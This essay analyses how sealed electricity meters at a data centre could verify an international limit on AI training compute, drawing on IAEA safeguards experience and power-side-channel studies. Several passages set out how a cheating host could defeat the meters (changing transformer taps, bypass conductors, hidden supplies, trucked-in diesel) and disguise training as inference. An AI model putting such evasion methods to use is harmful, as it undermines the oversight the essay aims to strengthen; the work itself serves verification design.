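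An instrument that loses its link to inspectors can keep measuring if it has power and free memory, and inspectors can collect the data later. The agency could hope to recover the Ukrainian data this way, but in Iran after June 2022 the instruments were in storage, so there were no data to recover. While the Ukrainian data were missing, though, inspectors in Vienna could not tell from the outage alone whether a shell had cut the cable or a soldier had unplugged it.

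From September 2022 the agency kept staff at Zaporizhzhia permanently. They could report why a line had failed, which the instruments could not do.

### How long a gap is too long?

The IAEA's three to four weeks applied to Iranian workshops, and an agreement on data centers would need its own figure. Suppose the 100 MW site described earlier has a grid connection that can carry at most 150 MW, and that inspectors are confident there is no other supply. If the meter records nothing for a time *t*, the most energy the host can have used without declaring it is

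(150 MW − 100 MW) × *t*.

An uncertainty of 50 MW adds up to 33,600 MWh over four weeks (672 hours), or just under 4 percent of the 876,000 MWh the site declares for a year. Over six months it grows to about 25 percent. If the agreement could tolerate a 5 percent error in the yearly total, the longest acceptable gap would be about 36 days.

The limit would be shorter for an agreement that banned large training runs, because 50 MW could power about 36,000 accelerators, at 1.4 kW each, for four weeks. The calculation also depends on the connection's capacity, so inspectors would need to check the transformers and cables before and after the gap. In Iran the agency had no comparable upper limit on how many centrifuges the workshops could have made over several years, especially since Iran had opened new workshops.

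If the data link fails but the meter keeps recording, its running total still gives the energy used over the whole period, and the uncertainty disappears once an inspector reads it. This is a good reason to spend money on the meter's battery and memory before a more reliable link.

### Removal as a warning

A host government that wants to cheat has to defeat the sealed meter, build a hidden power supply or openly remove the meter. Good seals make the meter hard to defeat. If the host removes the meter, other governments at least learn that something has changed, and they can act before the host has gained much.

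The warnings in these cases were clear, but the response was slow. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council imposed no sanctions until after the country's missile and nuclear tests in 2006. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Council until 9 September 2026, fifteen months later and more than four years after Iran had the cameras removed. Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the report the first such step in 20 years. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) presents the board's delays as repeated chances for Iran to change course.

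Military action came faster than the board's report. The agency was still verifying Iran's most highly enriched uranium in June 2025, but it lost access to the material because of the attacks. A warning may therefore lead to a response that ends the remaining monitoring.

Removing instruments is also poor evidence of what the host intends. North Korea removed the seals and went on to make plutonium for weapons. On the day the agency's board criticised Iran, four years after Washington had abandoned the deal that provided for the instruments, Iran gave notice that it would remove them. It may have acted out of anger, to gain bargaining power, or to hide centrifuges. The agency has not claimed that Iran diverted its uranium to weapons, only that it can't rule this out.

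An excuse makes the signal weaker still. As an illustration, suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a host is planning a violation. They expect 60 percent of cheating hosts to order the meter removed in a given year, against 5 percent of honest ones, which might do so in a political quarrel. If the host does order it removed, the chance that it is planning a violation rises to

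(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57 percent.

Suppose the meter stops reporting for three days after a reported power failure. Honest hosts have power failures too, so assume this happens in a given year to 80 percent of cheating hosts and 60 percent of honest ones. The same calculation then puts the probability that the host is cheating at only about 13 percent, hardly more than the inspectors' estimate before the outage. A cautious cheat would therefore prefer a series of small faults to an open refusal, and would want each fault to look beyond its control, as the damage at Karaj did to anyone who accepted that Israel was responsible.

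Inspectors could respond to the length of a gap instead of trying to prove its cause. The agreement might give the host 48 hours to restore the meter or admit an inspector with a portable one. If the gap lasted longer than the limit calculated above, inspectors could recount the accelerators and inspect the cables. An honest host would put up with some unnecessary visits after storms and equipment failures. A host that refused a visit could no longer blame the weather, though the other governments would still have to decide how to respond.

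## How would an independent electricity meter at a data center be built and sealed?

An inspectorate could buy most of the same metering hardware that power companies and their customers already use. At the $80 per MWh used earlier, a 100 MW site spends about $70 million a year on electricity, so both sides want accurate meters and have detailed rules for them. Those rules protect a buyer and a seller who can take each other to court, so an inspectorate would have to decide for itself what goes inside the seals and how to test the equipment once it is running.

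### The path of the electricity

A 100 MW site usually takes its power from the high-voltage network, here assumed to run at 132 kilovolts (kV), over at least two lines in case one fails. The lines end at a substation on or beside the site. Large transformers there lower the voltage to between 11 and 35 kV, and switchgear divides the supply among cables called feeders, which run to the computer halls and the cooling plant. Smaller transformers next to each hall lower the voltage to a few hundred volts.

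Inside the hall, the electricity passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over within milliseconds if the grid fails. Distribution units then deliver it to the racks of servers. Most servers have two power cords, each connected to a separate supply path.

The batteries last only a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. At many sites the generators can power the whole data center, giving it a complete second power supply that is normally idle but has a legitimate reason to be there. Some large sites also have gas turbines, solar panels or bigger batteries. Electricity from these sources doesn't pass through the grid connection, so a meter there doesn't measure it.

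### Measuring through transformers

A meter needs the instrument transformers mentioned earlier because it is never connected directly to a 132 kV line. A current transformer is an iron ring wound with many turns of thin wire, with the high-voltage conductor running through the middle. The current in the conductor produces a much smaller, proportional current in the wire. With a ratio of 600 to 1, 600 amperes in the conductor produce 1 ampere in the wire. A voltage transformer has two windings on one iron core, and the number of turns in each determines how far the voltage falls.

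Large supplies use three conductors, and when voltage and current rise and fall together, the power is

√3 × voltage between conductors × current.

At 132 kV, 100 MW requires about 437 amperes. The current transformers divide the current by 600, to 0.729 amperes, and the voltage transformers divide the voltage by 1,200, to 110 volts. The meter therefore receives √3 × 110 × 0.729 ≈ 139 watts, about the power of a bright incandescent bulb. It multiplies this by 600 × 1,200, or 720,000, to get 100 MW.

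Anyone who can change the scaling can change the reading without touching the meter. *Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), describes current transformers with several connection points, or taps, each giving a different ratio. If the host moves the connection from 600 to 800 while the meter still multiplies as if the ratio were 600, a 100 MW load reads as 75 MW. A wire across the current transformer's terminals would also lower the reading, because some of the current would bypass the meter. Pulling one of the three voltage fuses would typically make the meter miss a third of the power.

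The sealed boundary therefore has to include the transformers, wiring, meter, fuses and test terminals, as well as the stretch of high-voltage conductor on either side of the current transformer. Otherwise a second conductor could carry a tenth of the current around the outside of the transformer's ring, and the reading would fall by a tenth.

British rules already guard against accidental versions of these faults. Elexon administers the settlement system for Britain's wholesale electricity market. Its *Code of Practice One* (2012) covers circuits rated above 100 megavolt-amperes, which at a data center is nearly the same as 100 MW. It requires two sets of current transformers, one for a main meter and one for a check meter. The main meter's transformers may serve no other purpose, because extra equipment on the same wiring can make them less accurate. Each meter needs its own voltage fuses,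 and if a voltage supply fails, an alarm must reach a staffed location by the next working day. The edition in force since September 2025, *Code of Practice 1* (2025), still has sections on measurement transformers, data storage and sealing.

An inspectorate could copy this arrangement of main and check meters and own both. If the two normally differ by 0.1 percent and the difference suddenly grows to 0.4 percent, something has happened to one of them. To lower the reading without changing this difference, a host would have to alter both meters by the same amount at the same moment.

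The meter can draw its power from the line it measures. Elexon allows the data recorder to run off the voltage transformer if its supply is separate from the measuring circuit. The host then can't cut the recorder's power by switching off another supply. If the line goes dead, no electricity flows through it, but the clock and the stored data still need a battery. The British recorder must keep its clock running and its data intact for ten days without power, and have room for ten days of readings, far less than the 90 days between visits assumed earlier.

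### What an accuracy class promises

Manufacturers sell transformers and meters in accuracy classes. A class 0.2 voltage transformer may be wrong by up to 0.2 percent when the line is near its normal voltage. Current varies much more than voltage, so Elexon requires class 0.2S for current transformers and meters. The S means the class covers a wider range of current. A 0.2S current transformer is accurate to within 0.2 percent from 20 to 120 percent of its rated current. At 1 percent of its rated current, it may be wrong by up to 0.75 percent.

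The code also limits the error of the whole chain.

| Current, as a share of the rated current | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|
| 10–120% | ±0.5% |
| 5–10% | ±0.7% |
| 1–5% | ±1.5% |

The British government applied the same limits to large circuits in a contract for private networks, *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017). The looser limits at low current matter little because the load is then small. On a line with the 600-ampere transformers described above, the 1.5 percent limit allows an error of at most about 100 kW.

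The accuracy limits in the table apply only up to 120 percent of the transformer's rated current, so the rating has to be high enough for the largest load the connection can carry. The site described earlier has a connection for 150 MW, or 656 amperes, which is 109 percent of the rating of a 600-ampere transformer. If the host persuaded the inspectors to accept a 400-ampere model, the declared load would be within its range, but a load of 150 MW would reach 164 percent of its rating, and the accuracy limits would no longer apply.

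If all three components read 0.2 percent low, the total would be 0.6 percent low, outside the British limit. The code therefore lets engineers measure the transformers' errors beforehand and program the meter to correct for them, if they record each correction and the evidence for it. Inspectors would want the corrections and the transformer ratios in the signed record, because one false correction would lower every later reading.

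The transformers can also shift the timing of the current slightly relative to the voltage. At a power factor of 1, when the two rise and fall together, this hardly affects the reading. At a power factor of 0.5 it affects the reading much more, and the British limit widens to 1 percent. Data centers usually run at a power factor close to 1.

### Choosing the metering point

Suppose the site has two grid lines, five computer halls, a cooling plant and 40 diesel generators, with two feeders to each hall and two to the cooling plant. Inspectors could measure electricity at several levels.

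| Metering point | Number of metering points | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lines | 2 | Everything bought from the grid | Generators and other on-site sources |
| Feeders | 12 | Power to each hall and the cooling plant | Anything connected before the feeders, or below them |
| Low-voltage supplies inside the halls | About 50 | Power to the servers, without most of the cooling | Halls that nobody declared |
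| Distribution units at the racks | About 4,400 | Power to each rack | Racks that nobody declared |

The last figure assumes 32 accelerators to a rack, which gives about 2,200 racks, each with two units.

Baker and colleagues note that readings taken closer to the chips are easier to convert into amounts of computing, because inspectors don't have to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. They suggest putting electricity meters on the distribution units to count the hours the chips are active. But each of the 4,400 units would need its own seal and calibration, in rooms where the host least wants visitors. At ten minutes per unit, one inspector would need about 18 working weeks to check them all once.

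Metering at the grid connection needs only two sets of equipment, usually outdoors or in a separate building, and is the hardest to evade because all the grid power passes through that point before it branches. Putting the meter on the lower-voltage side of the main transformers would be cheaper, and Elexon permits this if the meter compensates for the losses in between. It would be a poor choice for a treaty, though, because some large transformers have a third winding that can supply equipment directly, and a meter on the ordinary output would miss that power.

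It would be sensible for the inspectorate to put its own sealed meters on the grid lines and on every on-site source. Forty generators would need only a few meters if they fed a few common switchboards. Inspectors could then use ordinary meters on the feeders as a cross-check, much as IAEA inspectors at Karlsruhe used the operator's unauthenticated charts.

### The energy balance

Electricity that enters the site has to go somewhere. Over any period,

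grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge = hall load + cooling + losses + battery charging.

The cooling figure can include offices and lighting. In a normal hour the site might take 100 MWh from the grid and nothing from its generators. The halls use 80 MWh, the cooling plant uses 15, and the batteries store 1. About 4 MWh is lost as heat in transformers, cables and power supplies.

Suppose a hidden cable brings 10 MW into the declared halls. The grid meter still reads 100 MWh, but the hall meters read 90 and the right-hand side adds up to 110, so inspectors would know that 10 MWh came from somewhere else. The balance would also show a discrepancy if the host diverted metered power to a hidden room, because the grid meter would read more than the known loads could use.

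The balance would not detect a hidden cable feeding a hidden room, because neither side of the equation would include that electricity and the two sides would still agree. The extra heat might reveal the room if it used the site's main cooling plant, as explained earlier, but a separate cooling system would remove even that sign. So although a balance can prove that the meters have missed something, agreement between the two sides doesn't prove that the meters have measured all the electricity.

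Batteries affect when the grid meter records energy more than how much it records. A battery that discharges 10 MW for three hours must be charged first, and if it charges on site, the grid meter counts that energy. To avoid the meter, the host would have to bring in batteries already charged. At about 4 MWh per shipping container, supplying a continuous 10 MW this way would take 60 containers a day, each on its own truck.

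Diesel is easier to bring in. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so supplying 10 MW takes about 60,000 litres a day, or two road tankers' worth. Two tankers would be easy to miss in a day's traffic, but the site would need about 60 a month. Generators normally run only for short tests, and inspectors could compare the metered output with fuel deliveries and the engines' running-hour counters.

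Inspectors also have to allow for errors in the balance. The grid meter might be wrong by about 350 kW, as calculated below, and the hall meters by about 120 kW together. If the cooling meters are accurate to within 1 percent, they add an error of up to 150 kW. The losses are the largest source of uncertainty because engineers usually calculate them rather than measure them. If the estimate of 4 MW is accurate to within 10 percent, it adds up to 400 kW. Combined as independent errors, these come to about 560 kW, enough to power 400 accelerators at 1.4 kW each.

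The manufacturer's test certificate would be a better guide to a transformer's losses than metering both sides and subtracting one reading from the other. A large transformer might lose 0.5 percent of the power passing through it, and each meter could be off by 0.35 percent, so the two errors together could be larger than the loss.

### Supplies that no meter covers

A single-line diagram shows every source, transformer, switch and load on a site, with the three conductors drawn as one line. The 2025 edition of Elexon's code has a section on these diagrams that the 2012 edition lacked. The host would supply one as part of its declaration, and inspectors would walk the site to check the diagram against the equipment, looking for incoming cables, transformers and switchgear missing from it. Ideally they would do this during construction, while the cables are still visible.

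Inspectors can also add up the ratings on the transformers' nameplates, which takes very little time. A site that declares 100 MW might reasonably have 200 MW of hall transformers, because each hall has two supply paths. If it had 350 MW, the operator might be planning to expand or might already be using power that the meters don't measure.

A more direct test is to switch off every power source the host has declared. With the grid lines open, the generators locked and the batteries disconnected, no part of the site should have any voltage. Operators run similar tests before a data center opens, to check that the generators take over, so inspectors could ask to attend. Once the halls are working, an operator would refuse to shut down the whole site, but inspectors could test one hall at a time during planned maintenance.

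The host would know the date of such a test and could switch off the hidden supply too, so the unpowered cable would go undetected. The test would reveal a forgotten or badly disguised connection, but it adds little against a careful host unless inspectors can also trace the cables or arrive at short notice.

They could follow the cables backwards from randomly chosen racks. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper published in June 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the general case for random checks. A host that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid being caught even once, whereas inspectors need to find only one violation. If a share *p* of the items breaks the rules and each check is reliable, *n* random checks find at least one violation with probability

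1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 7,100 accelerators on a hidden 10 MW supply would fill about 220 racks, or about 9 percent of the total when added to the 2,200 declared racks. An inspector who traced the power supply of 30 randomly chosen racks would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that did not lead back to a metered feeder. If only 1 percent of the racks were on a hidden supply, inspectors would have to trace about 300 for a similar chance.

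Inspectors would have to trace both of a rack's power cords, since one might run to a metered feeder and the other to a hidden supply. They would also have to be free to choose from every rack on the site, because the calculation doesn't cover racks they haven't been shown. Scher and Thiergart propose inspections to count the chips, and inspectors could trace some of the cables on the same visit.

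### The error budget

Suppose the meter, the current transformers and the voltage transformers each contribute an error of 0.2 percent. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is

√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.35 percent.

At 100 MW this is about 350 kW, enough to power about 250 accelerators. If all three errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 0.6 percent, or the power used by about 430 accelerators.

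A hidden 10 MW supply is almost 30 times the meter's 350 kW error, so inspectors would gain far more from a day spent looking for cables that bypass the meter than from improving its accuracy from 0.35 to 0.2 percent.

The error matters more at larger sites. At 1 GW, an error of 0.35 percent is 3.5 MW, enough to power about 2,500 accelerators. Measurement error alone could therefore hide an amount of computing that approaches what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, which an agreement might well cover.

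Taking more readings does not solve this. Random errors largely cancel over time because some are high and some are low. If each 15-minute reading had a random error of 0.1 percent, the average of a month's 2,880 readings would be uncertain by only about 0.002 percent. But a current transformer that delivers 0.2 percent too little current does so in every reading, so after a year its share of the total is still 0.2 percent too low. A steady 350 kW adds up to about 3,000 MWh in a year.

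A host can exploit a constant bias only if it knows the bias's direction, which it could probably infer from its own billing meter or the transformers' test certificates. Inspectors could remove most of the known bias with the corrections described above. They would do better to commission the transformer tests themselves, because a certificate from the host's laboratory might understate a transformer's error.

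Measuring separate lines with separate meters also reduces the total error. If ten sets of equipment each measured 100 MW of a 1 GW supply, with independent errors of 350 kW each, the total error would be about 1.1 MW, enough to power about 780 accelerators, instead of 3.5 MW. The errors would be independent only if the sets didn't share a cause of error. Ten meters adjusted against the same faulty reference instrument would all be wrong in the same direction, and adding more meters wouldn't reduce that error. To make shared errors less likely, the inspectorate could buy from several manufacturers and use more than one laboratory.

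### Meters that sign their readings

Utilities mostly protect their meters by controlling who can use them. The 2012 British code has four password levels. The lowest allows reading the data, the second correcting the clock, and the third changing settings such as the transformer ratios. The highest allows recalibration, which may also require breaking a seal on the meter. A treaty could keep this structure, give the host the lowest level and require both sides to be present for the others. But passwords don't protect a reading after it leaves the meter.

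Many public car chargers in Germany already use meters that digitally sign their data. German measurement law requires that drivers be able to check the energy they are billed for. Many manufacturers meet this requirement with a meter that signs a record of each charging session, containing the start and end readings, the time and a customer identifier. The driver can enter the signed record and the charger's public key into free software to check whether anyone has altered the record. Germany's national metrology institute is among the bodies that assess such equipment.

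This is close to what an inspectorate would need, and it shows that signing inside a certified meter is practical and affordable. The party who distrusts the meter's owner does the checking, as inspectors would. But a charging company with a few hundred euros at stake is a much weaker adversary than a state. A charger also works at a few hundred volts, so its meter and sensors can fit in one small housing. At 132 kV, the transformers' analog signal would reach the meter unsigned, so protecting that signal would still depend on seals.

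Cost should not be an obstacle. Cankaya wants verification equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. If an accelerator costs $30,000, the 71,000 at this site cost about $2.1 billion, and 1 percent of that is $21 million. High-voltage metering for two lines and several generator switchboards should cost much less. Inspectors' time and interruptions to the site would probably cost more than the equipment.

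### Sealing a live circuit

The IAEA developed its seals for containers, instrument cabinets and doors, which an inspector can walk up to and touch. The ground-level terminal box of an outdoor current transformer is easy to seal, but the 132 kV conductor at the top is in the open air, and an inspector has to stay well back from it while it is live. A metal wire seal there would be a hazard. A glass or plastic fibre doesn't conduct electricity, but rain and dirt on its surface might, and an electronic seal would have to work for years in a strong electric field.

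Enclosed switchgear would be easier to protect. Its conductors run inside earthed metal pipes filled with insulating gas, and the current transformers are mounted around or inside the pipes. To reach a conductor, someone has to switch the section off, remove the gas and unbolt a flange. If inspectors put seals on the flanges and recorded the gas pressure, which operators already monitor for leaks, the pipe would serve as a tamper-indicating enclosure. This is an inference from how the equipment works, and no inspectorate is known to have tried it.

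The transformers are best installed before the site opens, when inspectors can test them in a laboratory and watch the crew fit them. Elexon's *Code of Practice Four* requires one class of British metering to pass its tests before the circuit goes live, but lets engineers test another class with the power on. A treaty could follow the stricter rule for new data centers. Existing sites would need an outage on each line in turn. If either line can carry the full load, the halls could keep running.

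Recalibration raises a similar problem, because the transformers are part of the high-voltage circuit and testing them usually means taking the line out of service. Inspectors could test them during each line's planned maintenance, but then the host would choose the dates. Between tests, inspectors would have to rely on comparing the main and check sets, which would miss a fault that affected both equally. They can test the meter itself without switching anything off. The 2012 British code requires test terminals near the meter, where inspectors could connect a portable reference instrument and compare the two readings under the real load.

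It is also uncertain how often the equipment needs testing. Wound transformers have no moving parts and drift little, and the 2012 code requires them instead of types that contain capacitors, whose ratio can change with age and temperature. Electronic meters do age, and according to the Association of Meter Operators' *Code of Practice 4 (CoP4)*, Elexon planned to begin a round of sample tests on 16 February 2026 to see how older British meters lose accuracy near the end of their expected lives. An inspectorate could test randomly withdrawn meters in the same way. Removing a meter would break the seals and interrupt one of the two records, so the check meter would have to cover the gap.

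The parts are mature, but nobody has assembled them into a treaty meter and let a team with a state's resources attack it. Cankaya doubts that seals and similar measures can give full assurance against a highly capable adversary in the near future, and assumes that the parties will also use cameras, sensors or guards. An outdoor metering bay is easy to film because people have little reason to be inside its fence. A camera recording every visit would reveal much less about the host's AI work than one in a computer hall.

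## What could a genuine power reading show about AI training?

If nobody has tampered with the meter at the 100 MW site and no cable bypasses it, inspectors could have an accurate, complete record of the site's power use over 90 days. That record would be good evidence of the most computing the site could have done, and weaker evidence of whether the site operated as declared. What it would show about whether the site trained a model that the agreement forbids depends on how detailed the readings are and how hard the operator tries to mislead inspectors.

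### From megawatt-hours to operations

At a steady 100 MW, the site uses 216,000 MWh in 90 days. At 1.4 kW for each accelerator, as assumed earlier, it can run about 71,000 of them. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations (additions or multiplications) a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Ninety days last 7,776,000 seconds, so the site could have done at most

71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

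In real training runs, chips average less than their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of peak, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁶. Inspectors should still use the higher figure as their ceiling, since a host trying to exceed a limit would have a strong reason to run its chips efficiently.

The usefulness of the ceiling depends on where the agreement sets its limit. From October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with far lower limits, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring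 for those above 10²². The table applies the same assumptions to all three figures.

| Size of training run (operations) | Time the 100 MW site needs at peak speed | Average power over 90 days below which the run is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 16 days | 18 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 3.9 hours | 180 kW |
| 10²² | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 kW |

With a limit of 10²⁶, meter readings could rule out a violation at a site that averaged less than 18 MW, though inspectors would have to add up readings for as long as a single run might last, which could be more than 90 days. With a limit of 10²⁴, where the draft treaty's ban begins, readings could rule out a violation only at a very small site, because a 100 MW data center could exceed that limit in an afternoon.

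The ceiling also depends on the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of the A100, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100, as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If each A100 needed 0.8 kW in all, the site could run 125,000 of them, and its 90-day ceiling would be 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit numbers or 6.1 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit ones. A newer chip that did 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 2 kW would raise the 16-bit ceiling to 9.7 × 10²⁶. By replacing its A100s with such chips, a host could more than triple that ceiling while the meter still read 100 MW. Inspectors would therefore need a current inventory of the chips, and where they were unsure, they would have to assume the most efficient ones.

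None of this shows what the operations were for. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The site could in principle have trained more than 130 models of that size in 90 days. It could also have trained one much larger model, or trained none and spent all its electricity on inference, running finished models to answer users. Scher and colleagues also expect developers to get more capable models out of the same number of operations as algorithms and data improve, so a ceiling on computing does not set a fixed limit on what a model can do.

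A meter would work best if the agreement required the chips to be switched off. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips drawing no power can't be part of a violation, though shutting them down is expensive if they do useful work. Leaving them idle wouldn't be enough, because idle chips still use electricity. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, depending on what it had been doing before. If the site's lights, security and remaining equipment used 2 MW during a shutdown, inspectors would have to be sure that the power was going there, because 2 MW could also run about 1,400 accelerators.

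### Did the site do what it declared?

An operator could keep a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors would add up the chip time these jobs used and check that too little was left over for a violation, a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and similar sensors to estimate the total that the declared jobs have to add up to. To confirm that a job ran, inspectors could rerun parts of it in a data center that both sides trust.

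The accounting has to be very exact if the limit is low. If the register accounts for 95 percent of the 100 MW site's maximum, the other 5 percent comes to 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 28 times the draft treaty's ban. To bring the unexplained part below 10²⁴, the operator would have to account for all but 0.18 percent, which is less than the meter's error of about 0.35 percent. An honest operator's jobs also often do more work than they appear to need, because chips repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could claim such repetition to hide a second job.

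The energy used per operation also varies, and the meter can't detect this. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 chip multiplying large tables of numbers, the basic calculation in AI work. Each operation used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) with 32-bit numbers chosen to raise energy use, and 0.79 picojoules with 8-bit numbers that were all zeros. The same reading can therefore fit very different amounts of computing.

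A cheating operator could declare work that might plausibly be expensive, run it cheaply, and spend the energy it saved on something else. The hidden work would also have to fit into the time the chip had left. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most hidden work that a meter can't rule out and call it β. They express it as a share of what the chip could do in the whole period at the declared number format. If the declared work fills a share *h* of the chip's capacity, β is the smaller of these two amounts:

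spare energy: *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

spare time: (1 − *h*) × 2

The declared 16-bit work uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and hidden 8-bit work can use as little as 0.51. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the chip uses apart from its calculations. The factor of 2 is included because an A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

When *h* is 0.42, both amounts are 1.16. An operator that truthfully declared a chip to be 42 percent busy could, in the worst case, hide more operations than the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period.

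The worst case assumes that the operator can reach every favourable extreme at once, which may be impossible. The researchers therefore also ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy, one with only declared work and one with hidden work, and managed to hide 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The real maximum for this chip should lie between 0.41 and 1.16, even if inspectors have confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared format.

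Inspectors can narrow the range if they know more. If they re-ran the declared work and measured its energy use themselves, the worst case would fall to 0.34. They would also need to know the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation, and there is no ready method for checking it. Restricting the hidden work to realistic AI calculations, whose numbers are not all zeros, would bring the worst case down to 0.071, though this step rests on measurements of one layer of one language model in two configurations. Ruling out the low power draw of a cold chip would reduce it to 0.059.

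The measurements came from the A100s' own energy counters, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the method to a whole data center. As only a rough guide to scale, 0.059 of the capacity of 71,000 accelerators is about 4,200 accelerators, and 0.41 is about 29,000. A good meter's error at this site corresponds to only about 250. A more accurate meter would therefore do little to help inspectors who don't know how much energy each operation used.

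### Can power show what kind of work it was?

During a large training run, accelerators calculate and pause together, which gives the data center's power draw the rhythm described earlier. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's report that training the largest Llama 3.1 model made the data center's power jump by tens of megawatts. Inference serves many users at irregular times, so it should produce a less regular pattern.

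In the simulation study mentioned in the first section, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter for a whole site could pick up this rhythm. The main job at their simulated data center was either training or inference, with smaller training jobs in the background in both cases. Training produced a cycle of roughly one second, whose length drifted as it does in real runs. The team tracked the cycle with a program adapted from sonar and gravitational-wave research. When the operator did not try to hide, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of cases without a main training run.

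A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. When the researchers combined each day's results, false alarms fell to about one every thousand days.

They also tried eight ways for an operator to disguise the rhythm, and most of them failed. The best one left 13 percent of runs undetected after a day, but in a small training experiment it needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

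To detect a one-second cycle, the meter in the simulation must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Hourly totals would be enough to check an energy limit, but they would not show the cycle. A host would have to release these faster readings, which it has good reasons to protect, or let the meter analyse them internally and report only the result.

A regular cycle also does not prove training, because other repetitive jobs, including some kinds of inference, can produce one, and an A100's own power controls create a slower cycle. If the agreement allows small training runs, inspectors would still have to estimate each run's size from its energy use, which is only weakly linked to the number of operations. A large battery between the meter and the chips could hide the cycle entirely by charging and discharging in time with it. Inspectors would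 then need a second meter on the chips' side of the battery.

The researchers had to use simulated readings because companies do not release whole-facility measurements. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. The 96 percent result is therefore a reason to run the experiment at a real data center, but it is weak evidence of how often a treaty meter would be right.

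### Experiments on single chips

Researchers have taken measurements close to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply wires of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, such as leaving the chip idle. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

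The researchers then disguised training as inference in four different ways and made another 680 recordings. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the remaining one between 48 and 88 percent of the time, until they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when training updates the model. Detection then rose to at least 98 percent.

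Rahman and Tajdari tested more hardware and more disguises, but they used data from the chips themselves instead of an outside sensor. Once a second, they read nine measurements that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use. In 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier correctly determined whether a chip was training 98.2 percent of the time. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and improved the classifier in response, ending with 20 families of disguise. Accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43 and 87 percent.

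An operator that controls the software could falsify these measurements, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will have secure hardware to prevent this. Their result shows what power can reveal when combined with eight other measurements, but an electricity meter would provide only the power measurement.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector to recognize the work the operator had declared, rather than forbidden training as is usual, and to raise an alarm at anything else. Scher and Thiergart had suggested the same approach two years earlier. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were running permitted work, and record the chips' power. After that, they would watch only the power and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed.

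Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 running a small model. On the test day he inserted 192 episodes of training, lasting five seconds to four minutes, into ordinary inference. He excluded four from the results because the recording had cut them short. The detector found all the other 188, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The result depends on the first recording. If inspectors forget to record the idle chip, the alarm will be on nearly all the time the chip is idle, but they would notice and fix this. A dishonest operator could run a little training during the recording so that the detector treats it as normal. The detector would then miss hidden training without raising any unusual alarms. Inspectors can test for this by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found cases of contamination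 that this test would not catch.

At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, sensors on all 71,000 accelerators at the site would send inspectors about 8,100 false alarms an hour. They could ignore alarms from single chips and look for thousands at once, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. A whole-site meter would avoid this problem, but nobody has shown that the detailed patterns recorded beside one chip can still be recognised when 71,000 chips share a supply.

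Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that classifying chips' work from measurements such as power use was "likely difficult" against a state trying to disguise it. They thought that making training about 20 percent slower might be enough to make it look like inference, and that a government could easily accept that delay. The newer experiments suggest that disguise slows training more than this. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods slowed it by 28 to 69 percent, and the classifier still caught most of the disguised recordings.

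These experiments don't overturn the 2024 judgement, because none of them tested an opponent with a state's resources. The researchers invented the disguises themselves, usually on one chip and within a few months. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts its methods after studying the detector. A government could employ specialists for years, buy the same sensors and practise until the detector no longer caught it. It might also accept a 69 percent slowdown if the hidden model mattered enough.

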